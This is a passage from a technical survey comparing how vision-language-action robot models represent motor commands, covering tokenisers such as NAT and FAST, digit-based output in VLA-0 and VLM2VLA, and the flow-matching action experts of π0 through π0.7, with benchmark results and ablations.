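NAT then sorts the 14 tokens by time. The first four contain everything needed for the first vector, and the next three complete the second vector, which shares its first-stage token with the first. The third and fourth vectors follow the same pattern. The decoder is causal, meaning it computes the commands for each vector using only that vector and earlier ones. The robot can therefore carry out the first eight commands once the model has produced four tokens. At 30 Hz, eight commands last 267 milliseconds, during which the model can continue generating the rest of the chunk. A version without the causal restriction on the encoder and decoder scored 1.7 points higher, a difference within the margin of error.

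### Moving while the model is still decoding

A streaming tokeniser lets the robot act on the first tokens before the rest exist. Most simulations pause while the policy computes, which hides this benefit. Dong and colleagues instead kept LIBERO running at 20 Hz and had the arm stand still whenever it had no command ready. They used their own streaming tokeniser, ActionCodec2, which needs about nine tokens per second and no neural network. Their policy succeeded in 91% of trials with streaming and 73% when it released commands only after finishing each chunk. A policy using FAST succeeded in 36%.

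NAT uses a token prefix to make the next chunk continue smoothly from the commands the robot is still carrying out. If eight commands will run while the model prepares the next chunk, NAT encodes them as the start of that chunk and fixes the resulting first four tokens. The model then generates only the other ten, using the new camera image and the fixed tokens. Because the decoder is causal, the fixed tokens decode to roughly the commands already under way, and the rest of the chunk follows on from them. This needs no extra training, since the model always predicts tokens from the ones before. It cut the average jump between chunks from 0.126 to 0.065, on a scale where each command ranges from −1 to 1. Neighbouring commands within a chunk differed by 0.031, so the joins were still noticeable.

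In NAT, the whole chunk still depends on the image taken before the model started it. Dong and colleagues also tested a version that receives the robot's measured position, or the positions of the objects, after every command within a chunk. After further training by trial and error, this version grasped moving objects in 46% of trials, compared with 28% for the version that received this information only at the start of each chunk.

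### NAT compared with other tokenisers

Jawaid and colleagues collected 49,000 hours of movement from 156 data sets covering real and simulated robots, hand-held grippers and human hands. They left out the two types of robot arm used in their simulated tests, so NAT had to encode movements of robots that were not in this data. On LIBERO, NAT uses 9 tokens for one second of movement, FAST+ uses 24, and binning uses 140.

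The first comparison used small policies without a pretrained vision-language model. Every tokeniser was trained on the same 1% of the data and used about 28 tokens per chunk. One policy per tokeniser then learned tasks from four simulated benchmarks.

| Success rate | LIBERO-Long | Meta-World | RoboMimic | RoboCasa | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAT | 74.4% | 38.2% | 38.6% | 36.8% | 47.0% |
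| FAST | 68.6% | 39.4% | 35.1% | 30.8% | 43.4% |
| ActionCodec | 61.8% | 32.2% | 39.1% | 30.5% | 40.9% |
| OAT | 70.3% | 9.2% | 40.0% | 26.8% | 36.6% |

NAT's lead over FAST was small, and FAST was slightly ahead on Meta-World, but the gap was much wider in VLAs. The researchers trained two copies of a 450-million-parameter vision-language model on about 1,800 hours of robot data, one with NAT and one with FAST+, then fine-tuned both on the benchmarks. When the models output actions as tokens, the NAT model averaged 61.4% and the FAST+ model 37.4%. A NAT model without the 1,800 hours of training still reached 54.9%. Adding a flow-matching head raised both averages and nearly closed the gap.

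On a real robot arm, NAT succeeded in 55% of trials and FAST+ in 35%. Each had ten trials on each of four tasks, so the difference is 22 successes against 14, which could be due to chance. NAT did better at folding a towel, turning on a scale and putting a marker in a bin, but FAST+ placed grapes on a plate in 70% of trials, against 20% for NAT.

The gap between the two VLAs may depend on the backbone. FAST+ reached only 62% on LIBERO in this comparison, while FAST scored 93% in tests by Dong and colleagues and 95.5% in *Rethinking Causal Action Tokenization with Conditional Annealing in Flow Matching*, where CATOK scored 95.9%. The CATOK test favoured FAST because it started from a model already trained on FAST tokens. Xu and colleagues, who also used a backbone of about half a billion parameters, found FAST worse than binning on RoboTwin (17% against 24%), so FAST may need a larger model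 to work well. OAT's results vary just as much, from 57% on LIBERO in the CATOK test to as much as 96% in Dong and colleagues' tests. In all these comparisons, the researchers' own tokeniser had the best average.

Training NAT on human hand data alone worked almost as well as training it on its full dataset. On LIBERO-Long, success fell from 77.9% to 74.4%, while OAT, ActionCodec and NAT's predecessor lost between 18 and 33 points. FAST stayed at about 67% because its cosine transform does not depend on training data. The policies still learned from robot demonstrations, so the result concerns only the tokeniser. It suggests that recordings of people could help build tokenisers for robots with little data. The amount of data mattered even less than its source. A policy scored between 74% and 76% whether NAT had trained on 50 hours or on all 49,000.

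### Why accurate reconstruction is not enough

A tokeniser whose decoded movements match the originals more closely does not necessarily produce a more successful policy. In one experiment on LIBERO, FAST had a lower average error than NAT (0.0095 compared with 0.0144), but the policy with FAST succeeded in 66% of trials and the policy with NAT in 78%.

Reconstruction error measures how accurately the decoder reproduces a movement from the correct tokens, but a policy has to predict the tokens from images and sometimes gets them wrong, so the effect of a wrong token also matters. In FAST, a wrong token for a slow wave distorts the whole chunk. Tokens also stand for different numbers of coefficients, so one wrong token can shift all the later coefficients out of place. In NAT, codes that share most of their levels should decode to similar movements, which would make a slightly wrong code less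 harmful. Jawaid and colleagues suspect that this is one reason why success fell from 69% to 61% when they replaced finite scalar quantisation with learned codebooks, but they did not test it separately. Another of their results fits this explanation poorly. When the VLAs sampled tokens according to their probabilities instead of always taking the most likely one, the error of NAT's movements more than doubled, while that of FAST+ rose by about half.

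Small errors can also add up, because many robots receive commands as changes in position, so an error in one command carries over to the next. Dong and colleagues found that FAST reproduced single commands on LIBERO to within 1 mm but drifted by about 40 mm over an episode. ActionCodec2 avoids this drift by tracking the position the decoded movements have reached. For example, if the available steps are multiples of 10 mm and the arm should move 3.4 mm three times, rounding each movement separately gives 0, 0 and 0, which leaves the arm 10.2 mm behind. ActionCodec2 adds the remaining error to the next movement before rounding, which gives 0, 10 and 0 and leaves the arm 0.2 mm behind.

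A policy can partly correct such drift because it keeps receiving new images. When Dong and colleagues replayed decoded demonstrations without feedback, 90% of those encoded with FAST still succeeded, compared with at most 80% for the other tokenisers that work on whole chunks. But two of those other tokenisers, OAT and ActionCodec, produced better policies than FAST on LIBERO.

Xu and colleagues argue that better reconstruction leads to higher success. Among the four tokenisers whose error they report, those with lower error have higher success, with M2Tok best on both measures and FAST worst. However, their experiments also show an effect unrelated to reconstruction. M2Tok normally feeds the codebook vectors of earlier tokens back into the language model. Replacing these vectors with ordinary token embeddings, without changing the tokeniser, reduced success from 51% to 42%.

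The tokens still have to reconstruct movements accurately enough for the task. When Jawaid and colleagues cut NAT from 14 tokens per chunk to 7, reconstruction error rose from 0.025 to 0.040 and success on LIBERO-Long fell from 76% to 55%. But even when the average error is low, a single mistake can make the robot fail. On the grape task, NAT reproduced the demonstrations well, and its policy's predictions were closer to them than those of the FAST+ policy. In the failed trials, the gripper apparently did not go low enough and closed above the grapes. The robot carried out 16 commands before acting on a new prediction, so it may not have been able to correct its height in time.

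## VLA-0: writing motor commands as ordinary numbers

FAST and NAT add action tokens to the backbone's vocabulary, and the backbone has to learn their meaning from robot data. VLA-0, which NVIDIA researchers released in October 2025, adds no tokens and no action head (Goyal, Hadfield and colleagues, 2025). It is Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters, trained to write each motor command as whole numbers in ordinary digits. Lumine 2, a game agent, writes key presses and mouse movements as text in a similar way.

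### From prompt to movement

Suppose an arm takes seven numbers per command, each between −1 and 1, and the model has to predict two time steps. The prompt contains the camera images, the instruction "put the spoon on the towel" and a request for 14 whole numbers from 0 to 1000, separated by spaces, with no other text. The model might write:

`650 500 420 500 500 500 1000 660 500 400 500 500 500 1000`

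A program splits this into two groups of seven numbers and converts each number $n$ into $-1 + 2n/1000$. The first command begins with 0.30, 0 and −0.16. If a value of 1 means 5 cm, the gripper moves 1.5 cm forward and 0.8 cm down. The next three numbers, all 500, mean no rotation, and the last, 1000, means a fully open gripper.

Rounding changes a command by at most 0.001, about a quarter of the largest error with 256 bins. For finer control, a designer can ask for numbers up to 4000 without changing the vocabulary, because the same ten digits can form any number. One version of RT-2 also used familiar integers, but it represented each with a single token, so it was limited to integers that had their own token.

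The model writes the digits from left to right, so it sets the rough size of a movement before the details. However, as with bins, the loss ignores distance. It penalizes probability placed on a wrong first digit as much as probability placed on a wrong last digit, although an error in the first digit can be a hundred times larger.

### Training and its ablations

Goyal and colleagues trained all of the model's weights with the usual next-token loss. They made 64 passes through LIBERO's demonstrations, which took about 32 hours on eight data-centre GPUs.

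The researchers added one step to training, hiding random characters of the action text. Otherwise, as with binned tokens, the model could lower its loss by continuing the number sequence while making little use of the images. Without this masking, average success on LIBERO fell from 94.7% to 93.5%.

The other addition is a program that averages overlapping chunks while the robot moves, as in ACT. If three chunks give 640, 650 and 675 for the same number, the robot uses 655. Without averaging, success fell to 92.0%.

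A range of 0 to 250 gave a success rate of 93.2%, and a range of 0 to 4000 gave 94.2%. LIBERO's standard test has 2,000 trials, so differences of about one point could be due to chance, and only averaging had a clear effect.

### Results on LIBERO and a real arm

VLA-0 trained only on the benchmark's own demonstrations. Some of the models in the comparison had also trained on large collections of robot data.

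| Model | Output | LIBERO, no large-scale robot pretraining | LIBERO, with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-0 | Digits | 94.7% | not tested |
| π0.5 with knowledge insulation | Flow-matching head | 93.3% | 94.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Regression head | 91.9% | 97.1% |
| π0 | Flow-matching head | – | 94.2% |
| π0-FAST | FAST tokens | 71.8% | 86.0% |
| OpenVLA | Binned tokens | – | 76.5% |

Knowledge insulation stops the action head's error signal from changing the backbone. VLA-0 scored highest among the models without robot pretraining and roughly matched the pretrained versions of π0 and π0.5. OpenVLA-OFT, which was also pretrained, did better than VLA-0, mainly on the long tasks, where it scored 94.5% and VLA-0 scored 87.6%.

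These scores show that writing actions as digits can work well, but not that it works better than the other output formats, because the models also differ in backbone and training. The low scores for FAST tokens call for particular caution, since Dong and colleagues reached 93% with FAST.

Goyal and colleagues trained VLA-0 on four tasks for the SO-100, a low-cost robot arm, using 100 demonstrations per task. The tasks included pushing an apple and moving a cupcake. VLA-0 beat SmolVLA, a smaller model with a flow-matching head, by an average of 12.5 percentage points, even though SmolVLA had been pretrained on a large amount of data from the same type of arm. VLA-0 ran without averaging predictions, which would have required running eight copies of the model at once.

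It is less clear whether the recipe works on large, mixed datasets. Goyal and colleagues left training at that scale to future work. In *LAP*, Zha, Hancock and colleagues (2026) trained their own version of VLA-0 on data from many robots, and it predicted almost no movement. They think it overfitted to small numbers, which are a safe guess when the demonstrations are noisy and varied.

### Actions as Language and the rare-token test

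VLA-0 leaves the backbone's structure unchanged, but training can still overwrite the backbone's existing knowledge. Hancock, Wu and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent this in *Actions as Language* by combining text output with light fine-tuning. Their model, VLM2VLA, first lists the sub-tasks, then describes the next movement in words (such as "move down and slightly forward"), and finally writes the displacements along three axes and the gripper setting as decimal numbers. It does not control rotation. The researchers had Google's Gemini add the sub-tasks and descriptions to existing demonstrations from the WidowX arm for about $900.

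They fine-tuned Gemma 3, a vision-language model with 12 billion parameters, using low-rank adaptation (LoRA). This method freezes each original weight matrix $W$ and trains only two narrow matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product is added to $W$. With the inner dimension of 16 used here, a 4,000 × 4,000 matrix has 16 million frozen weights, and LoRA adds 128,000 trainable ones.

Hancock and colleagues argue that such a small change is enough only if the desired output is close to what the model already produces. Before any robot training, Gemma gave a much higher probability to movements written as language than to those written in rarely used tokens.

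To test whether familiar symbols matter, they trained a second version in which ten of the least likely tokens in the vocabulary replaced the digits 0 to 9. The data and training were otherwise the same, and the plans stayed in ordinary words. The table shows percent accuracy on five question-answering tests, with OpenVLA and its original backbone for comparison.

| Test | Gemma 3 before training | VLM2VLA, digits | VLM2VLA, rare tokens | OpenVLA's backbone | OpenVLA |
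|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU (university subjects) | 46.0 | 42.7 | 45.9 | 35.0 | 26.3 |
| TextVQA (text in photographs) | 68.9 | 64.9 | 64.2 | 42.5 | 0 |
| AI2D (diagrams) | 78.5 | 74.0 | 74.1 | 54.6 | 0 |
| ChartQA (charts) | 55.1 | 58.3 | 41.8 | 16.7 | 0 |
| RealWorldQA (everyday scenes) | 50.6 | 43.3 | 44.5 | 30.8 | 0 |

Both versions of VLM2VLA kept most of Gemma's abilities. The average over the eleven tests scored in percent fell from 63.9 to 59.6 with digits and to 58.0 with rare tokens. Nearly all the difference between the two versions comes from ChartQA. The digit version also did better on a twelfth test, which has its own scale. Hancock and colleagues conclude that LoRA was mainly responsible for preventing forgetting.

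The robot trials showed a larger effect of familiar digits. One task was to pick up the object above a picture of Ash Ketchum, a cartoon character who did not appear in the robot data. The version with digits succeeded in 60% of 30 trials, compared with 30% for the version with rare tokens. Digits also worked better when the instruction was in Spanish, Mandarin or Hindi. The two versions performed similarly on simple, familiar tasks. The rare-token version still had most of its knowledge, so digits apparently made it easier to use that knowledge when choosing a movement.

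OpenVLA did best on the simple familiar tasks, probably because it had trained on far more robot data, but it did much worse than VLM2VLA on the unfamiliar ones. That comparison is uneven, because VLM2VLA had outside help from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which compared the images before and after each movement and decided whether to repeat the sub-task or go on to the next.

### Does plain text preserve what the backbone knows?

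The rare-token test, the most direct evidence on forgetting, gives little support to the idea that familiar symbols prevent it, but the test covers only light fine-tuning. Digits might protect more knowledge when training changes every weight, as it did in VLA-0, although Goyal and colleagues did not test VLA-0 on question answering. OpenVLA's collapse does not show whether familiar symbols help either, because OpenVLA differs from VLM2VLA in backbone, data and training method as well as action format.

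*Enhancing Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models by Preserving Pretrained Representations* (Grover, Gopalkrishnan and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence that text helps a model learn to act. The researchers trained versions of OpenVLA with and without digits and co-training, and tested them on four tasks in SimplerEnv. With neither, the model succeeded in 35% of trials. Digits alone raised this to 50%, co-training alone to 51%, and both together to 78%. The combined gain is larger than the sum of the separate gains, which fits the researchers' view that a shared output format helps a model transfer what it learns from images and text to movement. Results varied by task, however, and with digits alone, success in opening a drawer fell from 17% to 1%.

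Grover and colleagues also found that their full method answered questions about images much better than OpenVLA. But that method wrote actions as digits, used co-training, and froze one of OpenVLA's two vision encoders, so the result can't show which of the three changes preserved the knowledge.

*TokenPB* (2026) compared four formats and found a smaller advantage for familiar text symbols, about two percentage points with or without compression. Without compression, average success was 93.0% with binned tokens and 94.9% with VLA-0's digits. With compression, it was 94.4% with ordinary FAST tokens and 96.8% when the model wrote the FAST tokens' numbers in digits.

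Zha and colleagues went further and described movements in phrases such as "move forward 5 cm". They trained two models with the same architecture and data, one with these phrases and one with FAST tokens. Both used a flow-matching head to move the robot. The model trained with phrases had a success rate about 15 percentage points higher on a type of robot included in the training data, and the gap was larger on robots that were not. Familiar wording may not be the only reason, because each phrase also summarises a chunk of actions as one overall movement in whole centimetres, which is an easier target than FAST's detailed description.

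A model that writes actions as numbers also needs to know what the numbers refer to. In *VLMs are Native Action Models*, Yi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen write movements in centimetres and degrees without any robot training. They drew the gripper's axes on the wrist camera's image and gave the model the distance to the nearest surface in front of the gripper. The model succeeded in 79% of trials on six simple tasks, about as well as π0.5 after fine-tuning on 30 demonstrations per task. Removing either the axes or the distance made it fail every time. Turning off its step-by-step reasoning reduced its success rate to 12%.

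### Demonstrations in the prompt

When actions are written as text, a prompt can include example movements in the same format as the model's answer. *ICI-VLA* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, September 2026) uses this to give a model relevant demonstrations without changing its weights. It cuts about 11,200 demonstrations into about 140,000 short examples, each with images, an instruction, the robot's position and the next 25 actions. A separate network picks three examples that suit the current scene and stage of the task, and a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen then writes the next actions.

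The researchers trained the network that picks examples to favor those with similar movements, which they identified by comparing the recorded gripper paths. During operation the correct path is unknown, so the network uses the images, instruction and robot position.

| Success rate | LIBERO | RoboTwin | Four tasks on a real ALOHA robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-0 | 94.5% | 34.6% | 63.0% |
| VLA-0 with examples but no masking | 71.5% | 10.7% | – |
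| ICI-VLA | 97.7% | 60.4% | 83.2% |

Examples made the model worse unless training also masked parts of the action text. Yang and colleagues designed the masking to stop the model from copying movements that don't fit the current scene, but they note that their experiments don't prove copying was the cause. Success on RoboTwin fell to 31.4% when examples were not chosen by movement.

The real-robot result is the best supported, with 1,000 trials per model, while each simulated task had only ten trials. The example library included demonstrations from the simulation benchmarks, and the tests could repeat the same tasks, so the simulation results are weak evidence that a model can learn a new task from examples. Yang and colleagues did not try the method with action tokens or an action head, so it is unclear how much of the gain depends on writing actions as text.

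### The cost of writing digits

If every digit and space takes one token, the 14 numbers in the earlier example take 57 tokens. Binning would need 14 tokens for the same numbers, and NAT uses 14 for a chunk of 32 commands. VLA-0 ran at 4 Hz on a fast consumer graphics card. VLM2VLA, which also writes a description of the movement, took a median of 6.1 seconds to produce each description and its actions, and 49 seconds in the slowest case.

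A model that writes free text can also produce something the robot cannot execute. About 10% of VLM2VLA's outputs had formatting errors and required another attempt. Yi and colleagues prevented such errors by letting the model choose only tokens that fit the format at each position. This raised a 0.8-billion-parameter model's LIBERO score from 73% to 83%.

Faster decoding can recover some of the lost time. In speculative decoding, a small model proposes several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass and keeps those that match its own predictions. *VSpark* (Yoo, Jang and colleagues, 2026) used this method to make four VLAs 1.3 to 2.1 times faster without changing their output. All four used compressed action tokens, so the gain for plain digits is unknown. *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* (2026) found that diffusion-based models produce action chunks 10 to 100 times faster than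 models that decode one token at a time, so even doubling the decoding speed would leave a large gap.

Zha and colleagues avoid the delay by using text during training only. On the robot, their flow-matching head computes the commands directly at 25 Hz.

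## From π0 to π0.7: a separate action network trained alongside action tokens

Zha and colleagues combine language in training with a flow-matching head on the robot. The robotics company Physical Intelligence developed a similar recipe over several models. The first, π0 (2024), had no action tokens. π0.5 (2025) used them in the first stage of training. π0.7 (April 2026) also learns from action tokens but never outputs them on a robot.

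### π0's backbone and action expert

*π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024) adds a 300-million-parameter action head, called the action expert, to PaliGemma, a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters. The action expert starts from random weights and outputs 50 commands at once, enough for one second of movement on a robot that runs at 50 Hz.

The two networks are connected only through attention, the part of a transformer that passes information between positions. Each position computes a query, a key and a value, then averages the values of other positions, giving more weight to those whose keys match its query. The expert's positions can read the keys and values that the backbone computes for the images and the instruction, but the backbone's positions can't read the expert's. This keeps the backbone's inputs close to those it had in pretraining. It also means that the backbone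 can run just once per chunk, because the expert can reuse its keys and values on every run.

### Flow matching

The expert learns to turn random noise into a plausible chunk. In training, a program takes a demonstrated chunk $A$, draws a chunk of noise $\epsilon$ of the same size, and mixes the two in a proportion $\tau$ between 0 and 1:

$$A^\tau = \tau A + (1-\tau)\,\epsilon.$$

At $\tau = 0$ the mixture is pure noise, and at $\tau = 1$ it is the demonstration. As $\tau$ grows, the mixture moves in a straight line from one to the other, always in the direction $A - \epsilon$. The expert receives the mixture, the value of $\tau$ and the backbone's keys and values, and predicts this direction. With $o$ for the images and $\ell$ for the instruction, the loss is

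$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{flow}} = \mathbb{E}\,\big\| v_\theta(A^\tau, \tau, o, \ell) - (A - \epsilon) \big\|^2.$$

Black and colleagues print the target with the opposite sign, but their rule for generating actions needs this one.

Suppose the action is a single number, the demonstrator chose 0.30 and the noise is −0.70. With $\tau = 0.4$, the mixture is 0.4 × 0.30 + 0.6 × (−0.70) = −0.30, and the correct direction is 0.30 − (−0.70) = 1.00. The expert receives only the mixture, and many pairs of action and noise could have produced −0.30, so it learns the average direction over all those pairs.

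On the robot, the program starts from fresh noise and follows the predicted direction in ten steps of $\delta = 0.1$:

$$A^{\tau+\delta} = A^\tau + \delta\, v_\theta(A^\tau, \tau, o, \ell).$$

If demonstrators always chose 0.30 in this situation and the noise is 0.90, the direction is −0.60. Each step then moves the number by −0.06, and after ten steps it reaches 0.30.

Suppose that half the demonstrators pass an obstacle on the left (−1) and half on the right (+1). From a starting value of 0.5, a perfectly trained expert would produce 0.45, 0.41, 0.37, 0.35, 0.35, 0.40, 0.53, 0.69, 0.84 and 1.00. Early on, the mixture is mostly noise and gives little information about the route, so the average direction points to the middle. Later, a value right of centre is much more likely to come from a demonstration that went right, so the direction turns right. From a start of −0.5, the values mirror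 these and end at −1. Trained policies may not split evenly between the two sides. In a Push-T test by Pan and colleagues, every sample went to the same side.

Black and colleagues train more often on mixtures that are mostly noise. They reason that working out roughly what to do from the images is harder than making the last small corrections.

### What the separate expert gains

The expert refines all the numbers in a chunk together, without rounding them to bins. π0 pads every command to 18 numbers, the count for its largest robot, so a chunk holds 900 numbers, and binning would use one token for each.

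The expert is also small enough to run repeatedly. On a consumer graphics card, π0 takes 14 milliseconds to encode three camera images, 32 to run the backbone and 27 for all ten runs of the expert. The total of 73 milliseconds is about a tenth of the time taken by the version with FAST tokens. A 50 Hz robot carries out 25 commands before π0 predicts again. Averaging overlapping chunks, as ACT does, made the policy worse.

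π0 learned from more than 10,000 hours of demonstrations on seven robot set-ups, plus the Open X-Embodiment data. It did far better than an OpenVLA model trained on the same mixture at folding shirts, clearing tables, bagging groceries and taking toast out of a toaster. The comparison is weak evidence for flow matching itself, because OpenVLA predicts one time step at a time and π0 predicts chunks. A 470-million-parameter version of π0 with no pretrained vision-language model also beat OpenVLA. That smaller version followed instructions much less accurately than the full π0, which could be due to its size as well as its missing pretraining.

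### How a new expert can harm the backbone

Training adjusts each weight according to a gradient, which measures how a small change in that weight would change the loss. In π0, the gradient of the flow loss passes back through the expert into the backbone, because the expert's predictions depend on the backbone's keys and values. The expert's weights start out random, so the early changes it causes in the backbone are partly random. These changes can overwrite knowledge from pretraining before the expert has learned anything.

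Driess, Springenberg and colleagues at Physical Intelligence investigated this problem in *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025). In one of their examples, π0 picks up a piece of trash when told to put a spoon in a bin. A model can learn to ignore instructions this way when it can usually guess the demonstrator's next action from the images alone. The researchers suspected that a backbone with damaged language knowledge relies more on these guesses.

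Freezing the backbone would protect its knowledge, but the frozen version scored 0% at folding shirts. PaliGemma had never trained on robot data, so its internal state apparently lacked information the expert needed. The backbone has to learn about movement from a signal other than the expert's gradient.

### Text and FAST tokens for the backbone

π0.5 got this signal from action tokens. Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, trained it in two stages. In the first, the model had no action expert and learned everything by predicting tokens: captions, answers to questions, the locations of objects, the next sub-task and robot movements in FAST tokens. Only 2.4% of the examples came from mobile robots doing housework, the job they wanted the model to do. In the second stage, they added an expert with random weights and trained it by flow matching, while the backbone continued to learn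 from tokens.

On the robot, π0.5 first writes a sub-task such as "pick up the plate", and the expert then computes the movement. If $\hat\ell$ is the sub-task and $a$ the chunk, the model's distribution is

$$\pi(a, \hat\ell \mid o, \ell) = \pi(a \mid o, \hat\ell)\;\pi(\hat\ell \mid o, \ell).$$

The movement depends on the original instruction $\ell$ only through the sub-task. So during operation, π0.5 still uses its token output for words but not for motor commands. It could clean kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data, in runs of 10 to 15 minutes.

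Driess and colleagues turned this into a single stage, in which the backbone and the expert learn at the same time. The combined loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\Big[-\sum_j M_j \log p_\theta(z_j \mid z_{<j}, o, \ell) \;+\; \alpha\, M^{\text{act}}\, \big\| v_\theta(A^\tau, \tau, o, \ell) - (A-\epsilon) \big\|^2 \Big].$$

Each $z_j$ is a piece of text or a FAST token. The mask $M_j$ is 1 for tokens the model should predict and 0 for tokens it only receives as input, and $M^{\text{act}}$ is 1 if the example includes a movement for the expert to learn. A captioned photograph contributes only to the first term, while a robot demonstration contributes to the first as FAST tokens and to the second as continuous numbers.

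Two restrictions separate the networks. The first prevents the expert's positions and the FAST tokens from attending to each other. Both describe the same movement, so the expert could otherwise learn to copy that movement from the tokens, which aren't available when the robot runs.

The second restriction is knowledge insulation. The expert still reads the backbone's keys $K_b$ and values $V_b$, but training treats them as constants. With $Q_a$, $K_a$ and $V_a$ for the expert's own queries, keys and values, each attention layer of the expert computes

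$$\mathrm{softmax}\Big(Q_a\,\big[\mathrm{sg}(K_b),\, K_a\big]^{\top}\Big)\,\big[\mathrm{sg}(V_b),\, V_a\big].$$

The stop-gradient operator $\mathrm{sg}$ leaves its input unchanged but sets its gradient to zero, so the flow loss trains only the expert and the token loss trains only the backbone. Because the two losses no longer train the same weights, the researchers could set $\alpha$ to 1.

Driess and colleagues note that stopping the gradient makes sense only if the backbone also learns to predict actions. To predict FAST tokens well, the backbone has to represent where the gripper and the object are and which movement fits the instruction. The expert can then use this information even though its gradient does not reach the backbone.

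### Ablations of the recipe

Driess and colleagues retrained several designs on their own robot data and tested them mainly on clearing a table and on putting objects in a drawer in an unfamiliar room.

| Design | What trains the backbone | What moves the robot | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | Flow loss | Expert | Often ignored instructions; needed 7.5 times as many training steps to clear the table about as well as the full recipe |
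| π0 with FAST tokens | Token loss | Tokens | Learned quickly and followed instructions, but took twice as long to clear the table |
| Frozen backbone | Nothing | Expert | Failed |
| Both losses, no stop-gradient | Token and flow loss | Expert | Good at clearing the table; followed instructions poorly without web data |
| Full recipe | Token loss | Expert | Best on both tasks |

Computing both losses adds about 20% to training compute, which is small compared with the saving in training steps. Slow decoding also made the version that outputs FAST tokens less precise, and it often failed to pull the drawer open.

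The case for the stop-gradient is less clear than the case for the token loss. When the training mixture included captions and questions from the web, the model followed instructions well even without the stop-gradient. But in a larger test with data from many robots, the model without it completed less of the table-clearing task. Removing the web data also reduced instruction following more in that model than in the one with the stop-gradient. The stop-gradient and the web data seem to protect the same knowledge, so either can partly replace the other. Web data was especially important for objects that were not in the robot data.

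Another result fits the idea that random new weights cause the damage. One of the designs, based on the image-generation method Transfusion, denoised actions inside the backbone itself and needed only small new layers to read and write them. It followed instructions better than π0 but ran more slowly than the full recipe.

These comparisons all used ten trials per task and design. Public benchmarks show a smaller benefit. On the DROID robot, the full recipe scored 0.55, π0 0.49 and the FAST version 0.45, each ±0.09. On the four standard LIBERO suites, the full recipe did practically no better than π0, and it scored 85.8% on the long tasks, almost nine points below OpenVLA-OFT. Insulated models still ignore some instructions. Driess and colleagues think this happens because a model can often predict the actions in the training data from the scene alone.

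### π0.7's architecture and prompt

*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) kept the recipe and enlarged both networks. The backbone is a version of Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters, and the expert has 860 million. The expert still predicts 50 commands at once, but in five steps instead of ten, and the robot carries out 15 or 25 of them before the next prediction.

The larger change in π0.7 is that the prompt can include information about how to perform the task, while earlier versions received only a short description of it. Training randomly omits parts of the prompt so that the model can work with whatever is available.

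| Input | Content | How often training leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| Language | The whole task and the next sub-task, such as "open the fridge door" | The sub-task in 30% of examples that have subgoal images |
| Episode metadata | Length of the episode in time steps, quality from 1 to 5, and whether the robot made a mistake | All of it in 15% of examples; each part in a further 5% |
| Control mode | Whether commands set joint angles or the gripper's position | Never |
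| Subgoal images | Pictures of the scene as it should look a few seconds later, from up to three cameras | 75% of examples |
| Earlier camera images | Up to six per camera, one second apart | 30% of examples |

The metadata lets the model learn from bad examples without imitating them when it controls a robot. The training data includes failed demonstrations and recordings of earlier models, with labels for speed, quality and mistakes. When the model runs on the robot, the prompt always specifies a quality of 5, no mistakes, and a length shorter than most recorded episodes.

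Ai and colleagues tested this on folding laundry. They trained eight models, with and without metadata, on the best 30%, 50% or 80% of the demonstrations or on all of them. The models with metadata kept improving as worse demonstrations were added, while more data could make the models without metadata worse.

A technique called classifier-free guidance can strengthen the effect of the metadata. At each step, the expert predicts one direction with the metadata, $v_{\text{with}}$, and one without, $v_{\text{without}}$. The program then exaggerates the difference:

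$$v = v_{\text{with}} + \beta\,(v_{\text{with}} - v_{\text{without}}).$$

If the two predictions for one number are 0.50 and 0.40 and $\beta$ is 1.3, the program uses 0.63. This pushes the movement further towards what distinguishes fast, clean episodes from average ones.

Subgoal images can specify what a sentence leaves open, such as how the gripper should hold a fridge handle. A separate image-generation model with 14 billion parameters produces them from the current camera images and the sub-task, and updates them when the sub-task changes or after four seconds. π0.7 trains on both real future images and generated ones so that it can tolerate flaws in the generated images when it runs on the robot. The sub-task comes from another model with the same architecture as π0.7 or from a person who coaches the robot step by step. With this prompting, π0.7 could perform some tasks and control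 some robots for which nobody had collected matching demonstrations.

Each prediction takes 38 to 127 milliseconds on one data-centre GPU, depending on how many images the prompt contains. Generating a set of subgoal images takes 1.25 seconds on four such GPUs, and the robot keeps moving during that time. To keep the motion smooth, training simulates delays of up to 12 time steps, and the expert learns to continue from the commands that the robot carries out during the delay.

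### Tokens that the robot never uses

π0.7 uses FAST tokens only during training. The backbone learns to predict them, but the action expert can't read them, and the model doesn't generate them when it runs on the robot. OpenVLA uses its action tokens both to teach the backbone which movement fits an image and to control the robot. Slow decoding and rounding errors are problems only for control, so tokens can be a useful training signal even when they would make a poor output.

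The choice of action tokens matters even when they are used only for training. When Driess and colleagues replaced FAST with one token per number, the model did worse than with FAST, though still better than with the flow loss alone. Keeping only every fifth time step worked better than keeping them all, which is consistent with Pertsch and colleagues' finding that a model learns little from neighbouring tokens that are nearly identical. FAST may not be the best choice, since Zha and colleagues' movement phrases and Kang and colleagues' X-Tokenizer both did better when used this way.

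A possible drawback of the separation is that nothing in the combined loss makes the two outputs agree. The backbone could predict tokens for passing an obstacle on the left while the expert steers right, so the backbone's token predictions are an unreliable guide to what the robot will do. The π0.7 experiments vary the prompt and the data, so the direct evidence that the token loss helps still comes from the smaller models of Driess and colleagues.

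### MolmoAct2 and Meituan-Robotics-0

Other developers have moved from action tokens to a separate expert. The open model in *MolmoAct* (2025) generated tokens describing the scene and a path for the gripper, then action tokens. Its successor in *MolmoAct2* (2026) uses a flow-matching expert because its developers consider tokens good for reasoning but badly suited to continuous commands at high frequency. Each layer of the expert reads the keys and values of the matching backbone layer, much as in π0. MolmoAct2 beat π0.5 and other strong models across seven simulated and real benchmarks, but comparing whole systems doesn't isolate the expert's effect.

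The robotics team of the Chinese company Meituan used tokens and flow matching one after the other. As *Meituan-Robotics-0* (2026) describes, they first trained a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen on 147 million image-and-text examples and robot data from 12 embodiments. The loss was

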